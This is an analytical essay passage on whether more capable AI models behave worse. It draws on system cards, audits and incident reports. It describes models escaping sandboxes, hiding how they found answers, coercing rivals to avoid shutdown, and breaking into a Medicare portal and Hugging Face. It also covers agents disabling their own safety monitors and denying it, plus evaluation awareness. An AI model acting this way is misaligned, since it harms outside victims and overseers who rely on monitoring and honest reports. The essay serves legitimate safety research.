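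The scores are useful mainly for comparing models. As Anthropic explains in its card for Mythos 5.1, the judge scores nearly every transcript on every trait, so even a conversation about savings gets a score for political propaganda. A low average for propaganda may only mean that few scenarios gave the model a reason to produce any.

Claude models audit other Claude models, which could bias the results. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the audit once with a version of the older Claude Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge, and once with Mythos Preview in both roles. The two runs produced different findings but ranked the models in largely the same order. This is a reasonable check against a model favouring itself, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both models share. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later card, objects that evaluators from one model family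 may agree because they share assumptions.

### The careful guide on the dangerous climb

Mythos Preview was much more capable than Anthropic's earlier models. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company limited it to partners who would use it for defence. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin, on essentially every dimension it could measure. It helped with misuse and behaved deceptively less than half as often as Opus 4.6. Yet Anthropic thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released.

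The explanation is an analogy with mountain guides. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger, because people hire the seasoned guide for harder, more remote climbs, and the added danger can outweigh the added care.

Anthropic gives three reasons why more capable models may pose greater risks. A more capable model can do more damage when it acts on a bad intention or misunderstands a request. It often chooses methods that an ordinary user wouldn't think of, which makes casual supervision harder. And because it usually does good work, people give it more access and check on it less. All three reasons can apply even if the model doesn't wish anyone harm.

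The card describes some cases of this, nearly all from earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out when an unexpected email arrived. Without being asked, the model also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. In another case, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation that was wasting computing power, and it stopped everyone's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful.

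In a third, more sinister-looking case, the model was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. It submitted the number without saying where it came from, and widened its stated margin of error so that the estimate wouldn't look suspiciously good. Researchers found internal activity associated with cheating and avoiding suspicion during the cover-up, but no worrying patterns when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident but hid the source deliberately.

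Anthropic is fairly confident that in such cases the model was trying to finish a task by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal, and the details support that. Similarly, a student who glimpses the answer sheet and then gets a question slightly wrong on purpose is cheating, but without malice toward the examiner. The behavior is still misaligned, and the model seems to have known that it was breaking the rules.

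The result that best fits the idea of models getting nastier comes from Andon Labs, which had an earlier version of Mythos Preview run a simulated vending-machine business against Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under the instructions, all but the most profitable competitor would be shut down. Mythos Preview made a rival dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut the rival off to dictate its prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate delivery that a supplier hadn't billed it for. Neither of the other models did anything like this, although both had already been more aggressive than earlier Claude models.

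Here, aggression rose from one generation to the next. But the instructions also rewarded ruthlessness. Squeezing the rival earned money and helped the model avoid a shutdown, so a model indifferent to its rivals would have had the same reason to do it. Andon Labs did not get to test the final version, which Anthropic expects to behave at least modestly better.

### Capability and audit results, April to November

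The later releases don't follow a simple pattern. The table ranks each model against those that Anthropic compared it with.

| Model (2026) | Capability | Result in behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Highest so far | Best so far |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Highest so far | Slightly behind Mythos Preview, about level with Opus 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5 (June) | Below the Opus and Mythos models | Behind Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 |
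| Opus 5 (July) | Not above Mythos 5 overall | Best so far |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Highest so far | Slightly behind Opus 5, ahead of Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 |

Some of these comparisons fit the idea that greater capability makes behaviour worse. Mythos 5, which Anthropic called the most capable model it had trained, behaved slightly worse than its predecessor. Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Opus 5 and also behaved slightly worse. Other comparisons suggest the opposite. Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 and behaved better. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was the least capable model in the table, and two more capable models behaved better. Anthropic reported its best audit result in July for Opus 5, which was not its most capable model.

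Refusal rates are just as uneven. Anthropic gave four models 61 malicious requests for help with coding, ten times each. Sonnet 4.6, the least capable model, refused 77%. Mythos 5, the most capable, refused 90%, while Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview both refused about 95%. In a related test of harmful tasks that involved using a computer, Opus 4.8 had the lowest refusal rate, 82%, despite its high rate on the coding requests, and Mythos Preview had the highest, 94%.

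The reason a score got worse also matters. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than Opus 5 to help people do harm and to believe unverifiable claims that they had permission. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or to say that it had finished a job when it hadn't. Under pressure it was less honest than recent Claude models, mostly because it more often followed instructions to state falsehoods that it judged fairly harmless. These results describe a model that is too accommodating. Such a model could be very dangerous if a fraudster used it, but the results are hard to read as a growing wish to hurt people.

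Mythos 5.1 also misbehaved without being asked to. While monitoring its own staff's use of the model, Anthropic found a case in which it invented a quotation from the user to approve a deletion that required the user's explicit permission. The deletion would have freed computing power that the user's experiment needed. Such attempts to get round restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored, and they served the user's task. Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions.

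Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to the blogger thezvi, its score on Anthropic's capability index implies that it is almost twice as likely as Mythos 5.1 to succeed at a given task. Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as low. The model handled harmful requests slightly less well, though thezvi suspects that the marking scheme wrongly penalized it in many of these cases.

### Why the trend can't settle the matter

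Five models from one company are a small sample, and Anthropic describes several of the gaps between them as slight. The audit also changed: by September, Anthropic was using about 2,100 scenarios instead of 1,150, with Mythos 5 as the judge. It ran the models it was comparing through the new version, so scores can be compared within one card but not across cards.

A more basic difficulty is that training methods changed along with capability. If each gain in capability raised the rate of bad behaviour by 10% while better training lowered it by 20%, models would behave better with every release, and anyone looking only at the scores would conclude that capability was harmless. If the company then neglected safety training for one release, the effect of greater capability would become visible.

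Capability may also help directly. Anthropic attributes the improvement in Mythos Preview partly to changes in training and partly to the more powerful model's greater discernment. That is plausible, since a model can't decline to help with a fraud it doesn't recognise. But Anthropic didn't vary the two separately, so the card doesn't show how much each contributed.

The releases are evidence against the simple forecast that each more capable model will be worse than the last. They don't show what would happen if a developer increased capability without changing the training. Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to that question because they gave the same bad lessons to models of different sizes.

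### Other developers and outside testers

Every result in the table comes from the company that sells the models. Outsiders can check some of this work, but often only by reading the company's documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, but does not evaluate the models.

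Anthropic used Petri, a public auditing tool, to compare an early version of Mythos Preview with several competitors' models, running 362 investigations on each. To reduce favouritism, it used investigators from two companies and averaged the scores of judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Mythos Preview scored at or near the top on every safety measure. However, the Claude models also showed more signs of recognising that they were being tested, so their scores might overstate their safety.

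OpenAI's releases look more like steady propensities combined with growing capability. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of that model's system card, thezvi judged the model's alignment similar to that of earlier models and saw a small additional risk from its greater skill as an agent. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did worse in at least one respect, cheating often in METR's tests. Google DeepMind concluded in its safety reports that two Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm, but Redwood Research disputes this.

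The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Its most encouraging finding was that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to. Both were also much less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with safety research.

In other external tests that Anthropic describes, testers gave each model the record of a task in which an AI had already begun to compromise the research, and watched whether the model would continue. Opus 4.6 continued in 3% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, compared with 12% for an early version of Mythos Preview and 7% for a later one. When Mythos Preview continued, what it told people did not match its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6.

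This is one of the few measures on which the more capable model was clearly worse, and the mismatch is the more troubling part. But language models are trained to continue text, and the text in this test already included a saboteur. Mythos Preview never started the sabotage itself, and a real model would meet this situation only if it or another AI had already gone wrong. The test mostly measures how easily a model takes on a bad role that someone has begun for it, which fits the persona account of Marks and colleagues.

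### Behaving well for the examiner

An audit can measure a model's propensities only if the model behaves the same way in the audit as it would elsewhere. Researchers say a model has evaluation awareness when it recognises or suspects that it is being tested.

Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they can also suspect one without writing it down. Anthropic therefore used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In about 29% of audit transcripts, the tool indicated that Mythos Preview had considered the possibility of a test without writing it down. In one scenario, the model was the shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and a customer wanted to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, but the tool described its internal activity as being about a safety evaluation.

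How alarming this looks depends on the unit of counting. The 29% is a share of separate conversations. The suspicion appeared in only 7.6% of the model's turns, even including those where it said so openly, but most full investigations contained at least one sign of it, perhaps partly because some investigators discussed the test with the model afterwards. In real coding sessions inside the company, the tool found signs of suspicion in about 0.3% of some 2,700 turns, so the model could evidently tell tests from real use to some extent. Anthropic had not applied the method to earlier models, so the figure can't show whether awareness rises with capability.

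Suspicion was especially common in scenarios involving shutdown, agents with a lot of freedom when the stakes were high, and agents that found evidence of wrongdoing by chance. These are the scenarios where one would most like to know how a model really behaves. The model's scores in them were not obviously different from those elsewhere.

To find out whether awareness of being tested was improving the results, researchers weakened patterns of activity that correspond to recognising a test in an early version of Mythos Preview, then ran the audit again. As a control, they also weakened patterns unrelated to tests. When test recognition was weakened, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, with the largest increase in helping people with misuse. Deception rose only slightly, with no transcript scoring above 4 out of 10, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even then, the model's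 rate of misaligned behaviour was lower than the ordinary rate for Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6.

If Mythos Preview had been hiding hostility because it knew it was being tested, weakening the patterns should have revealed some of it. Instead, the model mostly became more willing to comply with malicious users. This is the best available evidence that the good results aren't just an act, but it is incomplete because the researchers could weaken the patterns only so far before the model's answers began to break down, and they may have missed some patterns that matter.

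Models can also spot some tests easily if they look for them. UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked to, and it says it can't rule out that this changed their behavior. *Construct validity* argues that Anthropic underestimated Opus 4.8's awareness of tests. It says this shows that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant, not that the model is unsafe.

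### What the audit missed

The audit's worst failure can be explained without evaluation awareness. Anthropic had specialists test an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent. The specialists found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, when employees were using the model for real work. Anthropic eventually counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, and admits that it hadn't been aware of the level of risk when it first gave staff access.

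The main reasons were practical. The trouble arose in sessions that lasted for hours on a networked computer, which are hard for an investigator to fake. The testing group was also small, so it gave the model fewer kinds of work than a large company would.

Much of the worst behaviour was also very rare. Anthropic estimates that early versions knowingly broke a rule and tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. At exactly that rate, one in 100,000, a sample of 2,300 ordinary sessions would have only about a 2% chance of including a case. Auditors can improve the odds of finding such behaviour by deliberately creating temptations, but only those that somebody has thought of.

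Anthropic has since published a list of the audit's blind spots, which include long sessions, groups of agents working together, languages other than English, and tasks that a model can't complete without breaking out of its permitted environment. The company considers very rare behaviour an inherent limit of behavioural tests, because no feasible number of investigations would be enough to describe it well.

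The misses also affect the comparison between models. A more capable model gets longer and more complicated jobs, which audits imitate badly. An audit may therefore be fairly accurate for a weaker model that mostly answers questions but less accurate for a stronger model that runs a company's servers overnight. It would then understate the harm the stronger model does, and the mountain-guide comparison would be even more apt.

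### How much a clean result is worth

In November 2026 Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research objected that Google DeepMind's reports on Gemini 4 don't demonstrate a low risk of losing control of the models. This is different from saying that the models are dangerous. A developer that finds nothing wrong has shown that the risk is low only if its tests would probably have found a problem if there were one.

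Passing an audit is weak evidence that a model is harmless if a hostile model would probably pass too. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has hostile aims, and that a harmless model always passes the audit. If a hostile model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass reduces the chance of hostile aims to about 0.6%. If a hostile model would usually recognise the audit and pass 90% of the time, a pass reduces it only to about 9%.

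Anthropic does not believe that Mythos Preview has dangerous coherent goals, or that it is good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. The company acknowledges that the model was willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks, but doesn't think this implies a much higher risk of serious harm. Besides the audit, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from training, monitored its staff's use of the model and studied the model's internal activity, so a hostile model would have had to escape notice in all of these checks.

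That is a better argument than a clean audit alone, and the cover-ups lend it some support. They show that Anthropic's methods can catch a model hiding something, even when its written reasoning leaves the matter unclear. The company's monitoring also caught attempts to get round restrictions, none of them subtle. The lack of subtle attempts offers only limited reassurance, because monitoring would catch clumsy ones more often.

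Some of the evidence may also be getting weaker. Written reasoning is useful evidence about a model only if training hasn't taught the model to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic disclosed that an error had exposed the reasoning of Mythos Preview and other recent models to some training pressure of this kind. In another post, Redwood Research says it doesn't know whether Google DeepMind trains on its models' reasoning intentionally.

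More capable models may also be better at avoiding notice. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model will be harder to monitor. Researchers asked the model to show these abilities, and the results don't imply that it uses them against anyone. But the abilities make a clean result for a 2026 model less reassuring than the same result for a weaker one, unless the tests have improved as much as the models.

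Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports Anthropic's admission that errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation reflect a standard of rigour that would be "insufficient for more capable future models". Thezvi worries that the format of the later system cards makes this easy to forget. Each card argues from what has changed since the last one, so a company can dismiss every small change and keep relying on an old argument after it has stopped being credible.

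Anthropic's official risk ratings have risen, as this worry would suggest. In April the company called the risk from misaligned models very low, though higher than before. By September it rated the risk low. It made the change because it had become less certain after disclosures about how its models behaved during cybersecurity tests, not because it had found a model with hostile aims. It noted that external evaluators had caught those cases and its own evaluations had not.

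## Records of real incidents, from simple programs to AI agents

Records of real incidents can reveal behaviour that audits miss. Anthropic learned about some of Mythos Preview's worst behaviour only when its staff began using the model for real work. The records also include older programs far simpler than any language model, so they can be used to compare how capable a system was, how hostile it sounded and how much harm it did.

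### Harm from simple programs

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program, now known as the Morris worm, that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show how weak network security was and meant the program to go unnoticed. But he set far too loose a limit on repeat copies to the same machine, and they piled up until machines became very slow or crashed. By the usual estimate, the worm reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet.

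Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer, gave six people massive overdoses of radiation, and at least three died. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner traced some of the overdoses to a software fault that appeared only when an operator corrected a treatment setting within about eight seconds. An earlier machine had the same fault, but separate safety circuits kept it from hurting anyone. The manufacturer left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

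The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had forgotten to install new software on one of eight servers, and an obsolete function started running again on that server. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the stock market. Staff guessed that the new software was the cause and removed it from the seven servers that had been working properly, which made those servers malfunction too.

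None of these programs could represent a person, so none could intend to hurt one. Even Morris, the only person in these cases who set out to break rules, apparently didn't mean to do damage.

### What complexity does without malice

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained accidents like these in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought two properties made a system dangerous. The first is that its parts can interact in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people can't stop a fault before it spreads.

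A university has many complicated interactions, but it is loosely coupled, so a cancelled lecture rarely causes a crisis that day. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and engineers know roughly what will happen if it cracks. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that such a system will eventually have a serious accident that nobody intended, however careful its staff are. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, not because they happen often.

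This is complexity in the strict sense. Ten parts can interact in 45 pairs and a hundred parts in 4,950, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Knight's staff made the losses worse because they couldn't see how the old and new software interacted, and trading moved too fast for them to find out.

The parts that matter for an AI agent include the tools, servers and other agents around it as well as its own parameters. On Perrow's theory, a small model in a complex system could have more accidents than a huge one that works alone. The theory gives good reason to expect more harm from more complex systems, but that harm doesn't require any part of the system to have bad aims.

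Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, criticised the theory in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001), arguing that ordinary management failures explain even Perrow's main example. A similar fault had occurred at another plant 18 months earlier, but the lessons never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Staff at Knight also failed to act on a warning, when its computers sent them 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. If Hopkins is right, complexity makes accidents more likely, but an organisation that passes on warnings can prevent many of them.

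### Chatbots that sounded hostile

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist abuse and praise of Hitler. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and some of them had organised to teach it abuse. Some of its worst posts repeated what a user had told it to repeat.

The chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023 was much more capable. It sometimes called itself Sydney. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It also described to him fantasies of hacking computers and spreading false information. It told a student who had published its instructions that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

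Sydney could search the web and write replies, but it could not carry out its threats. Roose had asked it to describe its "shadow self", a psychological term for the hidden, darker part of a personality, which invited a dark answer. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and it limited their length. Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4. ChatGPT began using GPT-4 the following month without becoming known for threats, which suggests that Sydney's manner came more from its training and instructions than from the model's capability.

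In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said the cause was new instructions, not the underlying language model. It said the instructions, which were active for about 16 hours, had made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. Grok was far more capable than Tay, but by xAI's account it became abusive in much the same way, by copying abusive people.

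These posts hurt people, especially those whom the chatbots abused by name or as members of a group. But they did much less harm than the Therac-25, which produced no hostile language.

### The Medicare portal

In the most serious recent incidents, agents did harm without threatening anyone. On 18 June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on Australian public spending on medicines. A statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent then chose to "scale the fence".

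The agent reached non-public files, and TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* reports that it also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records, but it had seen combined health statistics and the names of internal files. Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected strongly to the way his government found out. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August but didn't report it until 10 September, when it sent an email to a public mailbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to checking and investigating the facts. The government hadn't noticed the breach itself, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will also examine why.

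OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and had taken actions that the company didn't intend. The evidence fits that account, since the agent broke in where it had been refused information that would help with its task.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case followed in July. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could break into software. It had turned off many of the safeguards it uses for customers, to find the limit of what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, many found a way to exchange messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

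According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used four accounts on other services without permission. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models and data.

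The main cause was a set of tasks that the agents couldn't solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat, which OpenAI attributes partly to earlier training that had rewarded cheating.

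METR had other AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the program that scored the test | 97 |
| Finding a solution or a record of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
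| Carrying out work that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

No category was about hurting Hugging Face, but two-thirds of the agents showed interest in passwords or computers that the whole group could use, as instrumental convergence would predict. OpenAI also saw some agents stop thinking about their own tasks and start collecting access for the group.

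Breaking into Hugging Face didn't improve the agents' scores. Many of them could already produce the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got it. OpenAI hadn't included that check in its version of the test.

Some of these agents ended their own tasks early, expecting to fail, so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. They seem to have cared more about the group than about the company they were attacking. A sacrifice made purely to hurt people would be good evidence of malice, but these agents made theirs to help one another.

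The agents often recognised that they were doing something wrong. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one stopped another from emailing a real researcher under false pretences. But METR found that ethical concerns very rarely changed what agents did. No agent tried to alert a human, and only three to six appear to have considered it. This looks like recklessness. According to Social Europe, Anthropic also described its own models' break-ins during testing as recklessness.

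Model size doesn't obviously explain what happened. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale, for about 5%. That comparison would be fair only if OpenAI had run the two in similar numbers. In a more informative later experiment, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold, with no change to its parameters, when it ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software.

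The incident also fits Perrow's theory. Thousands of agents that were meant to be separate shared one storehouse of software, and this hidden connection let one agent's discovery reach more than 50 others within a few hours. But Hopkins could point to missed warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and using the internet. When the storehouse failed in early July, the managers handling it didn't realise how much the messages mattered. OpenAI also wasn't running its monitors of agents' written reasoning on this test. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

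### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases of agents interfering with the tools that watch for misbehaviour. On 3 October an employee asked an agent to turn staff feedback into test questions, and told it not to post on the workplace chat service while searching there. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the agent at first decided this rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts, and that a second agent working for it warned against silencing them. The first agent then reversed its decision and had the alerts turned off. The monitor kept recording but no longer notified anyone.

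The other case was discovered three days later. An agent was copying part of a program from one project to another, under orders from another agent never to disable the monitor. It passed the job on with a looser version of that order, and the finished program had no monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

Both agents were doing ordinary programming work, and neither case harmed anyone outside OpenAI. The company didn't assign its highest severity rating to either case. It had also seen several cases of agents starting new programs with monitoring switched off.

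The agents may have been too eager to follow instructions and not understood why monitoring mattered. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks this could be what it calls "benign" over-persistence. The agents may instead tend to avoid being watched and look for excuses to do so.

OpenAI plans to distinguish carelessness from avoiding oversight partly with paired tests. An agent might get the same copying job twice, once with a safety monitor in the way and once with an unimportant visitor counter. If the agent removed both 30% of the time, it would probably be careless about anything that got in its way. If it removed the monitor 30% of the time but the counter only 2% of the time, it would seem to be avoiding oversight.

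Even the second result wouldn't establish malice, for the same reason that resisting shutdown doesn't. But the false denial is worrying because people rely on such answers to catch mistakes. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* adds that OpenAI cancelled the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because it was more deceptive than its predecessors. This is evidence that a new model can be worse than older ones in at least one important respect.

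### How words, capability and damage line up

| Case | Capability | Hostile words | Cause | Access | Damage | What is known of the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 (1985–87) | Very low | None | Software faults, no separate safety circuits | A radiation beam | Six overdoses, at least three deaths | None |
| Morris worm (1988) | Very low | None | Too loose a limit on copying | Computers on the internet | About 6,000 machines disrupted | None of its own; Morris wanted to expose weak security |
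| Knight Capital (2012) | Very low | None | Old software on one server | The stock market | Over $460 million | None |
| Tay (2016) | Low | Racist abuse | Users who taught it abuse | Public posts | Offence and distress | None apparent |
| Sydney (2023) | Moderate | Threats | Long or leading conversations | Chat and web search | Alarmed users | Unclear; possibly playing a role |
| Grok (July 2025) | High | Praise of Hitler | New instructions | Public posts | Offence and distress | Echoing users, according to xAI |
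| Medicare portal (June 2026) | Very high | None reported | A refused request during a test | The internet | Exposure of non-public statistics and file names | Answering a question |
| Hugging Face (July 2026) | Very high | None reported | Unsolvable tasks, weak isolation | The internet, other people's passwords | 41 machines and four private code collections | Passing a test |
| Weakened monitoring (October 2026) | Very high | None reported | Loose reading of instructions | OpenAI's own programs | Lost alerts, no outside victim | Disputed: finishing a job or avoiding oversight |

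In these cases, the damage depended much more on what a system had access to, such as the stock market in Knight's case, than on how hostile it sounded or how capable it was. The three systems that sounded hostile did little except upset people, and the only system that killed anyone didn't use language. Two of the simplest programs did the worst damage.

But a system's access depends partly on its capability. Engineers gave the Therac-25 its beam, and it could never have acquired another. The OpenAI agents gained access to Hugging Face without being given it, which a less capable system couldn't have done. Restricting access therefore becomes less effective as a system gets better at bypassing restrictions, even if its aims never change.

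One recent case doesn't fit neatly into the division between systems that make hostile statements and agents that don't. In September OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased research model had written notes telling itself to ignore its normal limits and be "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots". The company found this during training or testing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). The notes sound like fiction about machine rebellion, and on the persona account they might have come from such fiction. They could matter a great deal in an agent with wide access, because an agent that followed them would be ignoring its safeguards, whatever its motive.

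The table can't show how common such incidents are, because its nine cases are famous or unusually well documented, and people rarely write about hospital machines that work properly. It therefore doesn't establish that simple programs are more dangerous than capable agents.

### What the records leave out

Much of what the public knows about recent incidents comes from the companies responsible. In September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had never publicly disclosed the episode. The company has since introduced a system for reporting such cases, but an analyst told the Associated Press (in a story carried by ABC News) that the process is "internal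 and voluntary".

Outside investigators depend on the company's cooperation too. OpenAI let METR read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which is unusually open, but their agreement limited which questions the investigation covered. OpenAI also set the range of dates and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also says it worried that the investigation might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

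The published cases also don't include the number of tasks in which something could have gone wrong. If agents misbehaved half as often per task but carried out ten times as many tasks, the number of incidents would rise fivefold. A company that started looking harder would also find more incidents, even if its models hadn't changed. A growing list of cases is therefore weak evidence that models are becoming more prone to misbehave, though it may be good evidence that people are suffering more harm.

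The agents' aims are also uncertain, because investigators have to infer them from what the agents did and wrote. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had attacked it but not who was running them or which model they used. The company couldn't tell from the damage alone whether a criminal was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) described its models as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. By late August, METR had concluded that the agents mainly wanted to know how the test was scored. None of these accounts suggests malice on the models' part, but the explanation changed a good deal in six weeks.

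METR's account is provisional. The transcripts were so long that its investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them. More than 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had deliberately faked while looking for ways to fool the scoring program. The fakes METR found were small and obvious, but more convincing ones would have been hard to find.

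After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour, according to The Decoder. Better access to records would help these investigations but might not be enough. OpenAI had its own agents' records in the October cases and still said it had no "satisfying explanation" for why the agents weakened their monitoring.

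## Risk analyses of what makes a system dangerous at any level of capability

People can often work out what allowed an AI agent to do damage even when nobody knows why it tried. Several writers have analysed AI risk by identifying the factors that make such damage possible, and people could change most of these factors without making a model less capable.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe an AI system by its capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and strategic competence. Persistence is how long its activity continues, for example through memory or scheduled runs. Strategic competence is skill at dealing with people and systems that react to its actions. They also consider how weak the safeguards are and how far the system's behaviour departs from what its developers intended. A bad objective can cause trouble even in a simple system, such as the traffic controller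 in Pan's experiments, which left a car stranded on a slip road.

A system can cause harm without being high in all of these properties. A chatbot with no tools can hurt a patient if a nurse follows its mistaken advice about a dose. Sienicki and Sienicki don't put numbers on the properties, so readers can use them as a checklist but not to rank systems.

Risk analyses also distinguish a system's authority from its access. An accounts assistant may have permission only to suggest payments, yet hold a password that lets it make them. Requiring a person's approval closes this gap only if that person has the time, the knowledge and a real power to refuse, and a clerk who approves 400 payments an hour has little time to check each one.

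### Autonomy is not the same as ability

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sort AI systems into five levels by how much control the model has over what happens next. They work at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents later broke into. An online shop could use a model at any of the levels:

| Level | What the model might do for the shop |
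|---|---|
| Simple processor | Draft a reply for a person to read |
| Router | Decide whether an email goes to refunds or deliveries |
| Tool call | Fill in and submit a refund form |
| Multi-step agent | Keep working on a complaint until it decides the case is closed |
| Fully autonomous agent | Write and run a new program that handles refunds differently |

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up control. Their conclusion is a well-organised argument based on a review of research and product marketing, not on a count of accidents. They also find no clear benefit in full autonomy. That claim looks too strong now that agents write and run useful code every day, unless it applies only to agents that can run code outside the limits people set, a condition their definition includes in places.

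The best example in these risk analyses involves computers with hardly any ability. In 1980, American computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People compared the warnings from different systems and realised that the alarm was false. If the computers had been able to launch a counterattack by themselves, a simple fault could have started a nuclear war.

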